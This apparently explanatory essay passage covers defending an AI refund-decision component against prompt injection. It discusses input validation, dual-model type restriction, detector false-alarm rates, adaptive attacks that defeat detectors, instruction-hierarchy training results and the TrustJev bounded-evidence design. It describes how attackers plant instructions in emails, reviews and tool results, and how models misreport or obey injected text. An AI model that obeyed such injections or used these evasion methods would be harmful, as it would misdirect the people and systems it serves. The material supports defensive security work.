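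The merchant's schema should also fix the number format and the currency unit, so that no program has to guess what "1.200" means. Customers will still write amounts however they like, which is a good reason not to rely on the amounts in their emails.

### Purpose and the default route

The UK Department for Education's software security standard, *Processing user input*, tells developers to let a system process only the actions they have listed. The shop's web form could have a menu offering "refund of a service fee", "change of delivery" and "something else". Only the first choice would lead to the refund component. If a customer chose it and then asked for a new delivery address in the message box, her address would stay the same, because that route can't change addresses.

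People who send an email don't choose its purpose from a menu, so a model or a person has to identify it. A model can make mistakes here too, and an attacker who wants a refund will describe the message as a refund request. Purpose checks are therefore more useful against misdirected mail than against fraud.

Anything that fails a check, or fits none of the listed purposes, needs a default route that triggers no payment. For customers, that route is Manual Review. A merchant's malformed claim can go back automatically with a message such as "amount must be in dollars", which helps an honest merchant correct its software. The shop should give less detail when it suspects an attack, since an attacker could use it to revise the text. It also needs to limit how many cases one sender can put in the queue, or a sender could flood staff with nonsense and delay everyone else's refund.

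### What can become a closed field?

A form can replace the email from the customer who paid a $3 fee on an order that never arrived. The order number can be a field with a fixed format. The reason can come from a menu with choices such as "never arrived", "damaged", "charged twice" and "other". The amount can be a number field, or the shop can leave it out of the form and take it from the payment record.

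Customers still need free text for cases the designer could not list, such as a parcel left with a neighbour who has since moved away, or two orders that arrived in one box with one of them incomplete. That text doesn't have to go to the model. Under the $5 rule, the shop could decide routine cases from the closed fields and show the customer's message only to staff, who would read it when she chose "other" or when the records did not match her claim.

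The merchant's note can also go to staff if the reason code covers most claims. The order system's delivery-instructions text is meant for the courier, and the refund decision doesn't depend on it, so code can leave it out of the state.

With closed fields, some customers will choose the wrong reason, and many will write an email anyway. A merchant would have to adapt its software to the shop's format, which removes much of the convenience of free text. If nearly every case fits the menu, ordinary code may be able to make the decisions without a model.

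### Comparing claims with records

A well-formed value can still be false. SAP, a maker of business software, separates checks of syntax (type, length, permitted characters and values) from checks of meaning, such as the status of a business object or whether two inputs are consistent with each other. For a refund, the second group could run as follows:

1. The order exists and belongs to the account that is claiming.
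2. The payment service charged a service fee on it, and the fee was at most $5.
3. Nobody has already refunded that fee.
4. The carrier's record is consistent with the stated reason.

This catches a customer who paid $12 but writes that she paid $3, and a $4 claim that arrives as 400. A safer design would ignore the claimed amount and use the fee on record, so the customer would gain nothing by misstating it.

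The record has to come from a source the claimant doesn't control. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could block phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, while allowing honest ones. One successful set of instructions had the model check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link in the email. With instructions of this kind, the models detected up to 93.7% of phishing and wrongly blocked as little as 3.8% of honest mail.

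An attacker can satisfy that check by registering one domain and using it for both the address and the link. The detection rate fell by up to half on such emails. Litvak examined detailed replies in which models had let these emails through, and 98% contained reasoning consistent with treating the matching domains as a sign of honesty. The models had followed their instructions. The emails were synthetic, and 98.4% of the honest ones had matching domains, which made the rule look better than it would in most real mailboxes. Litvak concludes that fixing this weakness probably requires outside sources, such as a lookup of a domain's age.

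The refund check has the same weakness if the shop compares a merchant's claim with a tracking record that the merchant also supplied. The carrier's record is better evidence, though it may show only that somebody left a parcel at the door. No record shows whether a vase was already cracked when the customer opened the box. For facts like that, the shop can ask for evidence, have staff decide, or accept some losses below a fixed sum.

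Honest people will also fail these checks. A customer may add tax to the fee or quote it in another currency. A mismatch is therefore a reason for Manual Review rather than automatic refusal.

### Letting only restricted data types through

A form is no use when the necessary information arrives as prose. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the work between two models. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but can take no action. A privileged model chooses the actions and never receives that text. The basic form of this dual-model pattern prevents the privileged model from using anything the quarantined one found. Jacob and colleagues relax this by letting four types of value through:

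- whole numbers;
- decimal numbers;
- true or false;
- a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance.

None of these can hold a sentence, so an attacker's instruction cannot reach the privileged model. Values can be combined in a record or a list, but lists must be short because a long series of numbers could encode text.

Jacob and colleagues built three systems this way. A shopping agent bought products in a simulated store, where an attacker had planted text in a customer review to steer it away from the right product. The quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was, and the agent received the medians. A calendar agent received a list of possible time slots instead of the other person's emails. A programming agent received a bug's category, its expected difficulty, and the relevant files and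 line numbers instead of the written bug report. Another model then drafted three repair plans, and a quarantined judge selected one by number.

| System | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

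The protection caused no measurable loss when a few numbers or time slots contained all the agent needed. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. Each system was tested against only one fixed attack text, but the main support for the zero attack success rates is the design, which prevents attacks from succeeding, as long as success means getting the privileged model to carry out an inserted instruction.

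The guarantee doesn't cover the values themselves. Planted text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong number, and Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent deception. In the shopping system, the median limits the damage. If one of five reviews is hostile and the scores are 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, the median is still 8. If the attacker writes three of the five, the median can fall to 0.

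Taking a median can't protect a refund claim, because the claim comes from only one customer. Suppose the quarantined model reads the customer's email and returns the amount, the reason, and whether she is asking for a refund. A sentence in the email could make the model return 3 as the amount even though she wrote 12 elsewhere. The intermediate model that changed a credential's expiry date in the earlier case failed in the same way. Extraction can also go wrong without an attacker. For the customer who was charged the $3 fee twice, both 3 and 6 are defensible amounts.

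Restricting the data types that the quarantined model can return helps when the values are narrower than the decision and code can check them. A manipulated amount will not match the payment record. If the model wrongly returns "asks for a refund", the worst result is that the shop refunds a fee that met all its other conditions. But if the model returned a single true-or-false value for "this claim qualifies", it would make the whole decision, and an attacker would need to mislead only that model. Restricting the data type adds no protection in that case, because Approve and Manual Review are already a choice from a fixed list.

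Jacob and colleagues also report that finding a workable set of fields for bug fixing took considerable testing, and that running at least two models adds expense and delay. A second model may not be worth running for a $3 refund, especially if a web form can collect the same fields.

### Why most alarms from an injection detector can be false

A detector is a separate model or program that estimates whether a text contains a prompt injection, whereas the earlier checks judge a message's form or truth. The shop could run a detector on each message before it reaches the component and send every flagged message to staff.

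Suppose a large service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will find 99 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

Even with a detector this accurate, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false because honest requests far outnumber attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 honest requests.

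Something similar happened with a deployed browser agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected web pages that the agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and a search for suspicious phrases brought the total to 1,152,315. After duplicates were removed, three models voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect the agent. Only 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes, so at most about a tenth of the distinct pages the classifier flagged were confirmed.

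Chen and colleagues used the confirmed pages to build a test in which every attacked page has a copy without the injection. The table gives results for HTML pages. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates. The last column applies the detection and false-alarm rates to the service with 100 hostile requests in 1,000,000.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless pages | Share of alarms that would be real |
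|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.35% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.32% | 0.07% |
| Jev 1.13 | about 92% | 13.74% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% | 0.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained for this purpose, beat far larger general models. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 or more for the leading general models. But it had the advantage of training on other pages from the same collection, and its false-alarm rate rose to between 5.77% and 7.40% on two other page formats. Web pages also contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. A refund email has fewer, so a detector might raise fewer false alarms there, though it could still flag a merchant's honest "please credit the buyer."

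For a modest-sized shop, the number of alarms matters more than their quality. With 10,000 messages a month and a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would receive about 100 extra cases a month, each of which would take a few minutes and delay an honest customer's refund. The same rate would be intolerable if the detector blocked messages outright. But staff who find nothing wrong in case after case may start approving them without looking, including those that contain real attacks.

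A separate detector can catch attacks that the component would obey. Chen and colleagues tested whether 15 models followed injections during a task, and whether they flagged the same injections when asked only to look for them. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection when asked to look for one. The shop could get some protection by separately asking the same kind of model whether the input contains an injection, although that model would also be reading the attacker's words.

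### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Most detector scores come from fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with attacks designed for each one. The methods included automated search, training a model to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

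Four of the defences were detectors. Automated search succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Human participants also found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary business notices, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have flagged many more honest messages.

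The automated attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A customer of the shop would see only whether the money arrived. The results therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often a typical attempt succeeds. Human attackers may need less feedback, however. On a selected subset of the tests, human participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for automated search.

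Models released since then show the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks. Chen and colleagues tested injections from real websites on seven agents without the new detector. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, each revised based on the agent's last response, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 78.81 to 95.41% against the others. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded more often than those that had to change files or messages. A refund component may be closer to the easier case, since the attacker only needs to change its answer.

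Newer detectors have raised scores on fixed tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one that compares the sequence of words in a message with known attacks. It raised a combined measure of detection and precision by 34.6 percentage points on one benchmark without adding false alarms. On a second set, made up of harmless text that resembles attacks, false alarms rose by 2.95 percentage points. The full test against adaptive attackers is planned for a later version.

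Other detectors use the internal numbers a model computes while processing the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests them separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, because a signal may indicate either that an injection is present or that the model is following it. Some of the attacks had been revised after failing against the model, but the attacker never received the detector's scores, so this test is also less demanding than Nasr and colleagues' test.

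A missed attack can do extra harm if the software treats a detector's low score as proof of safety. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies cases in which a detector gives an attack a low probability, so the next program trusts the message. It also warns that testing a detector on a planted instruction by itself does not measure how well it finds one inside a document. The shop should therefore test a detector on complete emails and claims, and never let a low score override another check, such as a comparison with the payment record.

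### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot, such as "find the order whose number is ___", and sends the user's entry separately. The database then treats the entry only as a value to look up.

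The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and markings around outside text are all attempts to add that distinction. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping to eliminate them. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

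He is particularly wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist in its developer guide, also recommends lists of what to allow over lists of what to block. The restricted values of Jacob and colleagues come closest to a parameterised query, since each slot can hold only a value. But in a database query the customer's own entry fills the slot, whereas here a model that has read the attacker's text fills it.

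Filters still have some value. Nasr and colleagues, whose results are the strongest evidence against detectors, recommend them as a limited part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Google's scan of the web, described earlier, found mostly crude attempts. The benefit may be shrinking as models improve, though, because the unchanged injections in Chen and colleagues' test already failed in at least 96% of tasks, and a detector would mainly reduce the few that succeeded.

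Validation also helps prevent harm from accidents. David C's argument doesn't affect this use, because honest senders don't reword their messages to get past a check. If a merchant's software starts sending amounts in cents, its first claim will fail the comparison with the payment record. A customer who wants a new delivery date will reach the right department through the menu. If accidents cost the shop more than attacks do, the simplest checks may save it the most money.

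Rejected input is also worth keeping. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a log of failures can reveal an attack early. In the shop, if one account suddenly sends a series of claims with slightly different wording and the same wrong amount, someone should read them before one gets through.

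## Can the model itself weigh its sources correctly?

Input checks are meant to keep misleading text away from the model. Developers have also tried to make the model itself harder to mislead, either by training it on conflicts between sources or by changing how it computes an answer so that an email can shift the result only by a limited amount. Training has raised test scores a great deal but can't rule out failure. TrustJev, a design from October 2026, can rule out one type of failure, though not in a case like the $5 refund.

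### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranked the system role first, then the user, then text returned by a tool. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026).

They define the correct response by elimination. Begin with all possible responses and take the sources in order of rank. If some of the remaining responses satisfy the next source's instructions, keep only those. If none does, ignore that source and leave the set as it was. With Bᵢ₋₁ as the set that remains before source *i*, and Cᵢ as the responses that satisfy source *i*,

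Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

For the customer who demands $200, the set starts as Approve and Manual Review. The shop's rule leaves only Manual Review. Her demand allows only Approve, which the rule has already removed, so the demand has no effect. If the component also wrote her a reply and she asked for it in Spanish, that request wouldn't conflict with anything, and the model should honour it.

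An ordinary language model doesn't run this procedure. Training can make it more likely to respond in line with the ranking, but can't guarantee that it will. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three stages at which a model can fail: finding the relevant instructions, working out which of them still apply, and producing a response that follows them. A model could therefore find the $5 rule, rank it above the email, and still answer Approve.

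OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Zhang and colleagues count five levels of authority in it: root, system, developer, user and guideline. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, neither developers nor users can override root and system rules, but users can override some lower ones. For example, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite a default policy against abuse. A shop that builds on an OpenAI model would write its $5 rule at the developer level, which ranks above the customers' user level.

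### What training has achieved

A model can do well on conflicts by learning a shortcut, such as refusing every request that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this when training GPT-5-Mini. Their tasks are simple enough for a short program to grade. One asks for a response containing the word "kiwi". Another asks the model to find the latest city name in a message and return it in a fixed format, which is close to what a decision component does.

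During training, a second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule. It tests each draft on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and uses the grade to revise it, until it runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini is then rewarded for responses that follow the higher-ranking rule. In one group of tasks, the request only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

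GPT-5-Mini handled 94.1% of conflicts correctly on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. It improved from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on those between system and developer. The model also became slightly less useful in general. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

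When the researchers trained the model without the tasks that only look forbidden, its average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but its score for accepting harmless requests was 83.1% instead of 95.0%. In the shop, a loss like that would leave honest $3 claims waiting in Manual Review.

The training made attacks take more effort but did not prevent them. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success, and let them keep revising their attacks. These testers broke 36.2% of their tasks on the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% on the trained version, although they averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained version and 33 on the original. When the same model also checked each response for violations, they still broke 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the finished GPT-5-Mini, and the attacking model's success rate rose as its training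 went on.

OpenAI also used automated attackers to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override a higher-ranking instruction and 99.79% of indirect injections, the latter up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, which rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content.

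These are very high scores, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, which use the same kind of automated attacker as the training. Small failure rates also add up. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.21%, then 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%.

Nor would the shop necessarily get Astra's resistance, since OpenAI's Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna.

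*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 configurations of models from many developers on 2,323 conflict scenarios, running each scenario five times per configuration. In some scenarios, the user's request conflicted with the system message. In others, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a product description, contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranking requirement.

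| Model | System message against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Models that did well in one column tended to do well in the other, but there were exceptions. Grok 4.20, for example, withstood users almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did but often followed tool results. A shop that tested its component only with hostile customer emails might therefore miss how it handles a merchant's claim returned by a database query.

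The models' resistance also depended on the type of instruction. On average, they resisted in 86.8% of cases when a tool result contained an instruction to reveal the details of another support ticket, but in only 45.4% when the instruction was to misreport information the tool had returned. Misreporting is the greater danger for a refund, because the model can report $12 as $3.

A warning in the system message can help. With no warning, the 32 configurations resisted tool instructions in 63.4% of cases on average. A brief note that tool results are untrusted raised this to 69.3%, and a detailed warning about prompt injection raised it to 76.2%. The effect varied widely by model. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen 3 235B at about 5%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites older evidence that stating the ranking in the prompt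 often helps little. The shop can easily add a warning, but it has to test whether the warning works on its own model.

### Are a few levels enough for many senders?

The five levels don't separate all of the shop's senders. The shop's own rule belongs at the developer level, but the merchant's note, the customer's email and the text from the delivery-instructions box would all reach the model as user messages or tool results. When two instructions have equal rank, the version of the hierarchy that Guo and colleagues gave their checking model gives priority to the later one. Suppose the shop allows each merchant to set a stricter refund limit, and one order contains goods from two merchants with different limits. The limit in the later message would then apply.

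*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a drawback of having too few levels. The study trained a model on five levels, then merged the top three into one for comparison. This required discarding about 17% of the training pairs, because both instructions in each of those pairs now had the same rank and the hierarchy no longer determined which one to follow.

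Sometimes nobody has ranked the sources. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested three open-weight models on conflicts between a user's stored preferences and a company's written procedures, such as a preference that named an old server when the procedure required a new one. Which source a model followed depended on the type of conflict, the model and the order of the texts. Pandey then added an explicit instruction that the procedure takes absolute precedence. The two stronger models still disobeyed it in 3 to 10% of runs, and the smallest model followed the procedure less often than before in some types of conflict. The shop could create the same problem if its finance and customer service departments each wrote standing instructions for the component without agreeing on whose came first.

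Zhang and colleagues propose that the application attach a privilege number to each instruction instead of relying on message roles. The number can be a rank, where 1 overrides 2, or a score, where the higher number takes priority. An instruction at the start of the prompt explains the numbering. Developers can add as many levels as they need without retraining the model.

The ManyIH benchmark tests whether models can use such tags. It has 427 coding tasks with up to 12 levels, which are the tasks with twelve style instructions described earlier, and 426 tasks with up to 7 levels, taken from the work of 46 real agents. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should prevail, and in the coding tasks the program must also work. When the benchmark appeared in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored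 33.2%. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

The all-or-nothing scoring understates how well the models handle any single conflict. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average, so a model that satisfied each of them 87% of the time, independently, would pass only 0.87⁶ ≈ 43% of the tasks. A refund claim with one conflict is much easier. But ManyIH contains no disguised attacks, so a hostile message could do more damage than these scores suggest.

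The six models tested were between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points less accurate on the hardest version of the coding tasks, with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, than on the easiest, with 6 levels and no conflicts. Levels and conflicts increased together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the drop.

Changes to the tags that kept the order of priority the same also affected the results. Switching from ranks to scores lowered coding accuracy by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 points for Opus 4.6. When the researchers shifted each score by at most three, five of the six models switched between pass and fail on 8 to 17% of tasks. A shop that used tags would need to retest the component after renumbering its senders.

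GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting tested. Typed models built for speed, such as Kev, score the options in a single pass without writing out any reasoning first, so they may be poorly suited to long rankings. The 40% figure describes the leading models of early 2026. Later models, including Astra, may do better, but no scores for them appear to have been published.

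Zhang and colleagues assume someone trustworthy assigns the tags, and warn that an attacker could put a high-privilege tag on a malicious instruction. The shop's code would have to remove any tags that a customer types into an email.

The shop may not need many levels, though. Under the $5 rule, neither the merchant nor the customer has authority to instruct the component, so two levels are enough: one for policy and one for evidence. More levels become useful when several senders are allowed to set rules, as with the merchants' stricter limits. They don't help with conflicting reports of fact, such as whether a parcel arrived.

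### Putting a limit on the evidence

Several designs separate policy from evidence more firmly than role markers do. StruQ puts them in separate channels with protected markers, neutralises imitations of those markers in outside text, and trains the model on examples that contain injections. SecAlign trains the model to prefer legitimate responses over ones that obey an injection. DRIP alters the network's internal representation of the data and reinforces that of the instruction. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) surveys another method, which adds a signal for each token's privilege at every layer.

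Xu and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind set no explicit limit on how far evidence can shift the scores of the possible answers. Their own model, TrustJev, does. It is small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. The application arranges the input as the policy, the allowed answers, the evidence, and then the allowed answers again. It also neutralises any text in the evidence that imitates the markers between these parts.
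2. The model computes a policy score *a* for each answer, using only the policy and the first copy of the answers. The software blocks access to the evidence at every layer of the network, so nothing in an email can change *a*.
3. From the same trusted material, the model sets a budget β, which is the most that evidence may add to or subtract from any score.
4. The second copy of the answers does have access to the evidence. From it the model computes an evidence score *e* for each answer and converts this into a correction, *r* = β tanh(*e* − ē), where ē is the average of the evidence scores. The function tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, so *r* stays between −β and β however forceful the email is.
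5. The final score is *z* = *a* + *r*, and the answer with the highest *z* wins.

The guarantee follows from the limit on *r*. Let *m* be the gap between the highest and second-highest policy scores. At worst, the evidence lowers the leading answer's score by β and raises a rival's by β, which narrows the gap by 2β. If *m* is greater than 2β, the leading answer still wins.

Suppose the shop suspends automatic refunds for a week and changes the policy to "Send every claim to Manual Review". The model gives Manual Review a policy score of 6 and Approve a score of 1, so *m* is 5. With β = 2, an email can at most lower Manual Review to 4 and raise Approve to 3. Manual Review still wins because the email can narrow the gap by only 4, which is less than *m*. With β = 3, an email could lower Manual Review to 3 and raise Approve to 4, and the component would approve a refund during the suspension.

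The shop's probability threshold adds some protection. A lead of 1 gives Approve a probability of about 0.73, which is below the 0.9 the shop requires, so the claim would still go to staff. To reach 0.9, Approve needs a lead of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). An email could produce that lead only if β were at least 3.6.

Relevant facts must still be able to change the answer, so Xu and colleagues train the policy scores differently for two kinds of case. If the policy alone settles a case, the correct answer should lead by more than 2β. If the case depends on outside facts, the policy scores should be roughly equal so that the evidence can determine the answer.

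### Resisting an injection or ignoring the evidence?

A test that consists only of attacks can't distinguish a component that uses its input correctly from one that ignores it. Suppose the shop tests its component with 100 emails that each request more than $5 and tell the component to approve. A component that always answers Manual Review passes all 100. The shop would discover the fault only if it also changed the amount in each email to $3 and checked that the answer changed to Approve.

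Xu and colleagues built AuthorityEvidenceBench on this principle. Each case has six versions: the original, one with an injected instruction, one with a changed fact, one with a changed policy, and two with the same overriding instruction, placed in the policy in one and in the evidence in the other. Code calculates the correct answer to each version. The researchers compare versions in pairs and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. The answer should stay the same when an instruction is injected but change when the fact is changed.

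TrustJev answered 98.27% of the fact-change pairs correctly. The researchers also used the paired tests to measure what each part of the design contributes. Letting evidence into the policy scores lowered accuracy on the injection pairs by 5.14 percentage points but barely changed accuracy on the fact-change pairs. Removing the special training of the policy scores lowered accuracy on the fact-change pairs by 3.98 points. Early versions of the model recognised authority well but responded less reliably to changed facts, a weakness that a test containing only attacks would not have exposed.

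### How TrustJev compares with its rivals

Xu and colleagues compared TrustJev with 14 alternatives on the three sets of tasks they had used to test Jev. Their main measure, Balance, is the harmonic mean of accuracy without attacks and accuracy under attack, so it is low if either is low. A component that was right in 50% of ordinary cases and 100% of attacks would score about 67%, rather than the 75% a simple average would give. The table gives the Balance of TrustJev and some of the alternatives. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further on the tasks.

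| Model | TensorTrust | IHEval | AuthorityEvidenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustJev | 90.11% | 99.44% | 99.46% |
| Kev, fine-tuned | 88.83% | 98.35% | 98.59% |
| StruQ | 88.77% | 98.38% | 97.31% |
| DRIP | 87.39% | 97.14% | 94.48% |
| SecAlign | 85.93% | 97.18% | 96.03% |
| Jev | 76.56% | 98.83% | 94.96% |
| Kev, as released | 56.10% | 40.52% | 46.77% |

TrustJev had the highest average on all three benchmarks, but it led the best rival on each by only 0.57 to 1.05 points. Fine-tuning made a far larger difference, raising Kev's Balance by 33 to 58 points and bringing this ordinary decision model close to TrustJev. Jev did not have this extra training, so the gap between Jev and TrustJev is little evidence about their designs. Comparing TrustJev with and without its separate policy scores and limit on evidence gives a better estimate of what the design contributes. Without them, its Balance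 fell by 3.7 points on TensorTrust, 1.2 on IHEval and 4.4 on AuthorityEvidenceBench.

Xu and colleagues adapted the versions of StruQ, SecAlign and DRIP discussed here for choosing between answers. The originals might perform differently on their intended tasks.

TrustJev's lead was larger when an attacker had several attempts. The researchers compared it with seven of the rivals, using 32 attacks for each case. TrustJev answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the fine-tuned Kev, the strongest rival. After a single attack, the difference between them was only 2.18 points. A model can therefore look almost as safe as another when tested with one attack per case, yet be much easier to break for someone who keeps trying.

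However, those 32 attacks were fixed in advance and not revised in response to TrustJev's answers. The researchers acknowledge that fixed attacks do not establish resistance to adaptive ones. When Nasr and colleagues tested other defences, attackers who adapted had success rates above 90%, which is a reason to wait for a similar test of TrustJev before relying on its lead.

In a further trial, Xu and colleagues used real alerts from nearly ten subsidiaries of a company whose headquarters decides which alerts need an expert. They built 178 cases from 10,349 log entries and wrote 581 attacked versions themselves. The table shows the results on the attacked versions. A "downgrade" means treating a serious alert as ordinary, and an "upgrade" means the reverse.

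| Method | Accuracy | Serious alerts downgraded | Ordinary alerts upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustJev | 97.65% | 2.35% | 2.36% |
| Jev | 92.56% | 16.53% | 0.00% |
| Extraction, then fixed rules | 61.63% | 6.09% | 64.79% |
| Extraction, then a text classifier | 58.04% | 14.07% | 64.79% |

Jev was 92.56% accurate, but its errors were one-sided. It downgraded one serious alert in six and never upgraded an ordinary one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed incident does. The shop has the same reason to look at its two kinds of error separately, because a wrong Approve loses money while a wrong Manual Review wastes a few minutes.

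Extraction followed by fixed rules did poorly because injected text caused the model to extract the wrong facts, which the rules then applied. Extracting a few values and letting code decide, as advised earlier, therefore gives much less protection when the code has no independent record, such as the shop's payment record, to check the values against.

The trial ran offline, using attacks that TrustJev's designers had written. TrustJev answered in about 42 milliseconds and Jev in about 201, but the researchers ran TrustJev on their own hardware and excluded network delays from their timings for local models. The results show that the method can work on real company data, but not how it would perform against the people who submit the alerts.

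### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only when *m* is greater than 2β. Xu and colleagues found that this condition held in every case that the policy alone could settle, and the protected answer was always correct. The condition held in none of the cases that needed outside facts.

That zero follows from the purpose of the design. If a fact in the evidence has to be able to change the answer, it is impossible to guarantee that evidence will never change it. With three possible answers, the budget β can't exceed about 8.5, so evidence can overcome a lead of at most about 17 points. In the cases that needed facts, *m* mostly fell short of 2β by 13.5 to 16.6 points, which means that after training, almost the whole decision depended on the evidence.

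The $5 refund is a case of this kind. Until the component has the amount, the policy favours neither Approve nor Manual Review, so the email has to be able to determine the choice. TrustJev's resistance to an instruction in that email then depends on its training, as it does for any other model. It still answered more than 99% of attacks correctly in such cases, which is an excellent test result but not a proof. The design also doesn't help against a customer who lies about the amount.

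Even where the guarantee holds, it protects whatever preference the model has learned, right or wrong. Suppose the shop words its suspension badly, and the model gives Approve a policy score of 6 and Manual Review a score of 1. With β = 2, the model approves every claim that week. Because of the guarantee, no email could change that, not even one from an honest customer asking for a person to look at her case.

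The application also has to put each piece of text in the right part of the input. If the shop's code treated the whole order record as trusted because it comes from an internal system, a sentence from the delivery-instructions box would enter the policy scores with full authority, and the budget would not restrict it.

TrustJev is also limited when there are many senders, because it distinguishes policy from evidence but makes no distinction within the evidence. A merchant's claim and an anonymous email therefore share one budget. A natural extension would give each sender a separate budget. The corrections would then add up, so with budgets β₁ and β₂ the margin would have to exceed 2(β₁ + β₂). Xu and colleagues did not test this extension.

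The shop could try to extend the guarantee to refunds by putting the decisive fact in the trusted material. Its code would look up the fee in the payment record and write "fee charged: $12" next to the policy. The trusted material would then be enough to decide the case, and a suitably trained model could in principle give Manual Review a lead that no email could overcome. But the same code could also compare the $12 with $5, so the shop wouldn't need the model for that comparison.

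## Can code outside the model keep the sources apart?

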